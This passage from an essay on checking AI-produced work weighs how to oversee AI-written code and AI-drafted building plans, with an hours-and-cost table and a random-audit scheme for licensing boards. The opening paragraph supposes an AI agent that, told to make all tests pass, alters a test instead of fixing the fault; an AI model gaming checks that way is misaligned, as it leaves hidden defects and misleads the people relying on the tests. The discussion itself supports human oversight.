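The argument is weaker when a failure is hard to see or undo. A flaw that exposes customers' passwords may cause no visible trouble until a thief finds it, and restoring the old version of the code won't undo the theft. Tests can also repeat the mistake in the code, especially if the same AI system wrote both. An agent told to make all the tests pass might change a test instead of fixing the fault. So someone should approve the tests and control who can change them, even if nobody reads the code.

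This approach works poorly for buildings. An engineer can test a computer model of a floor as often as necessary, but can't test the building itself by first opening it to 1 percent of its occupants.

### The forty plan sets with checks added

Suppose the firm with forty plan sets a week combined several of these remedies. An engineer would confirm each building's uses and loads with the client before the AI system started drafting. Software would check the calculations against those loads, which might shorten the engineer's own review from six hours to four. Another engineer would then review every design, spending one hour on each of the 35 simple buildings and eight on each of the five riskiest. An auditor would examine three randomly chosen sets a week, enough to reach 149 in a year. These hours are guesses, but they give an idea of how much time the checks would take.

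| Step | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Confirming uses and loads with the clients | 20 |
| Reviewing the forty designs | 160 |
| Independent review, according to risk | 75 |
| Auditing three approved sets | 18 |
| Total | 273 |

If each engineer had 30 hours for review, the firm would need ten engineers instead of one. At $150 an hour, the checks would cost about $1,020 a building, only slightly more than the $900 for a six-hour review alone, because the software would take over some of the engineer's work.

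A board could not verify all of this. The firm could choose easy planted errors or report only its best audit results, and no outsider can measure how hard an engineer thought about a design. But a board could require the firm to file two dated documents with each set of plans: a record of the uses and loads the client confirmed before drafting, and the independent reviewer's record, with the engineer's response to each problem. A clerk could check whether either was missing.

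The board could then question the engineer, without notice, about a few randomly chosen sets. It would need 149 sets to show that serious faults were rare, but far fewer to catch someone who wasn't reading the plans. If an engineer had studied five of the forty sets and sealed the rest unread, a random pair would include at least one unread set 98.7 percent of the time. An engineer with a good memory for drawings might bluff through a few questions, but probably couldn't keep it up for an hour.

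Regulators already use most of these parts separately. British Columbia requires the independent review and its records, and in Florida a consultant picks two projects from each list that a disciplined engineer submits. Using the parts together on engineers who have not been disciplined would require new rules in most places, and funding for the examiners. The examiner should also call the client to ask what each room is for, since every later check depends on the answer.
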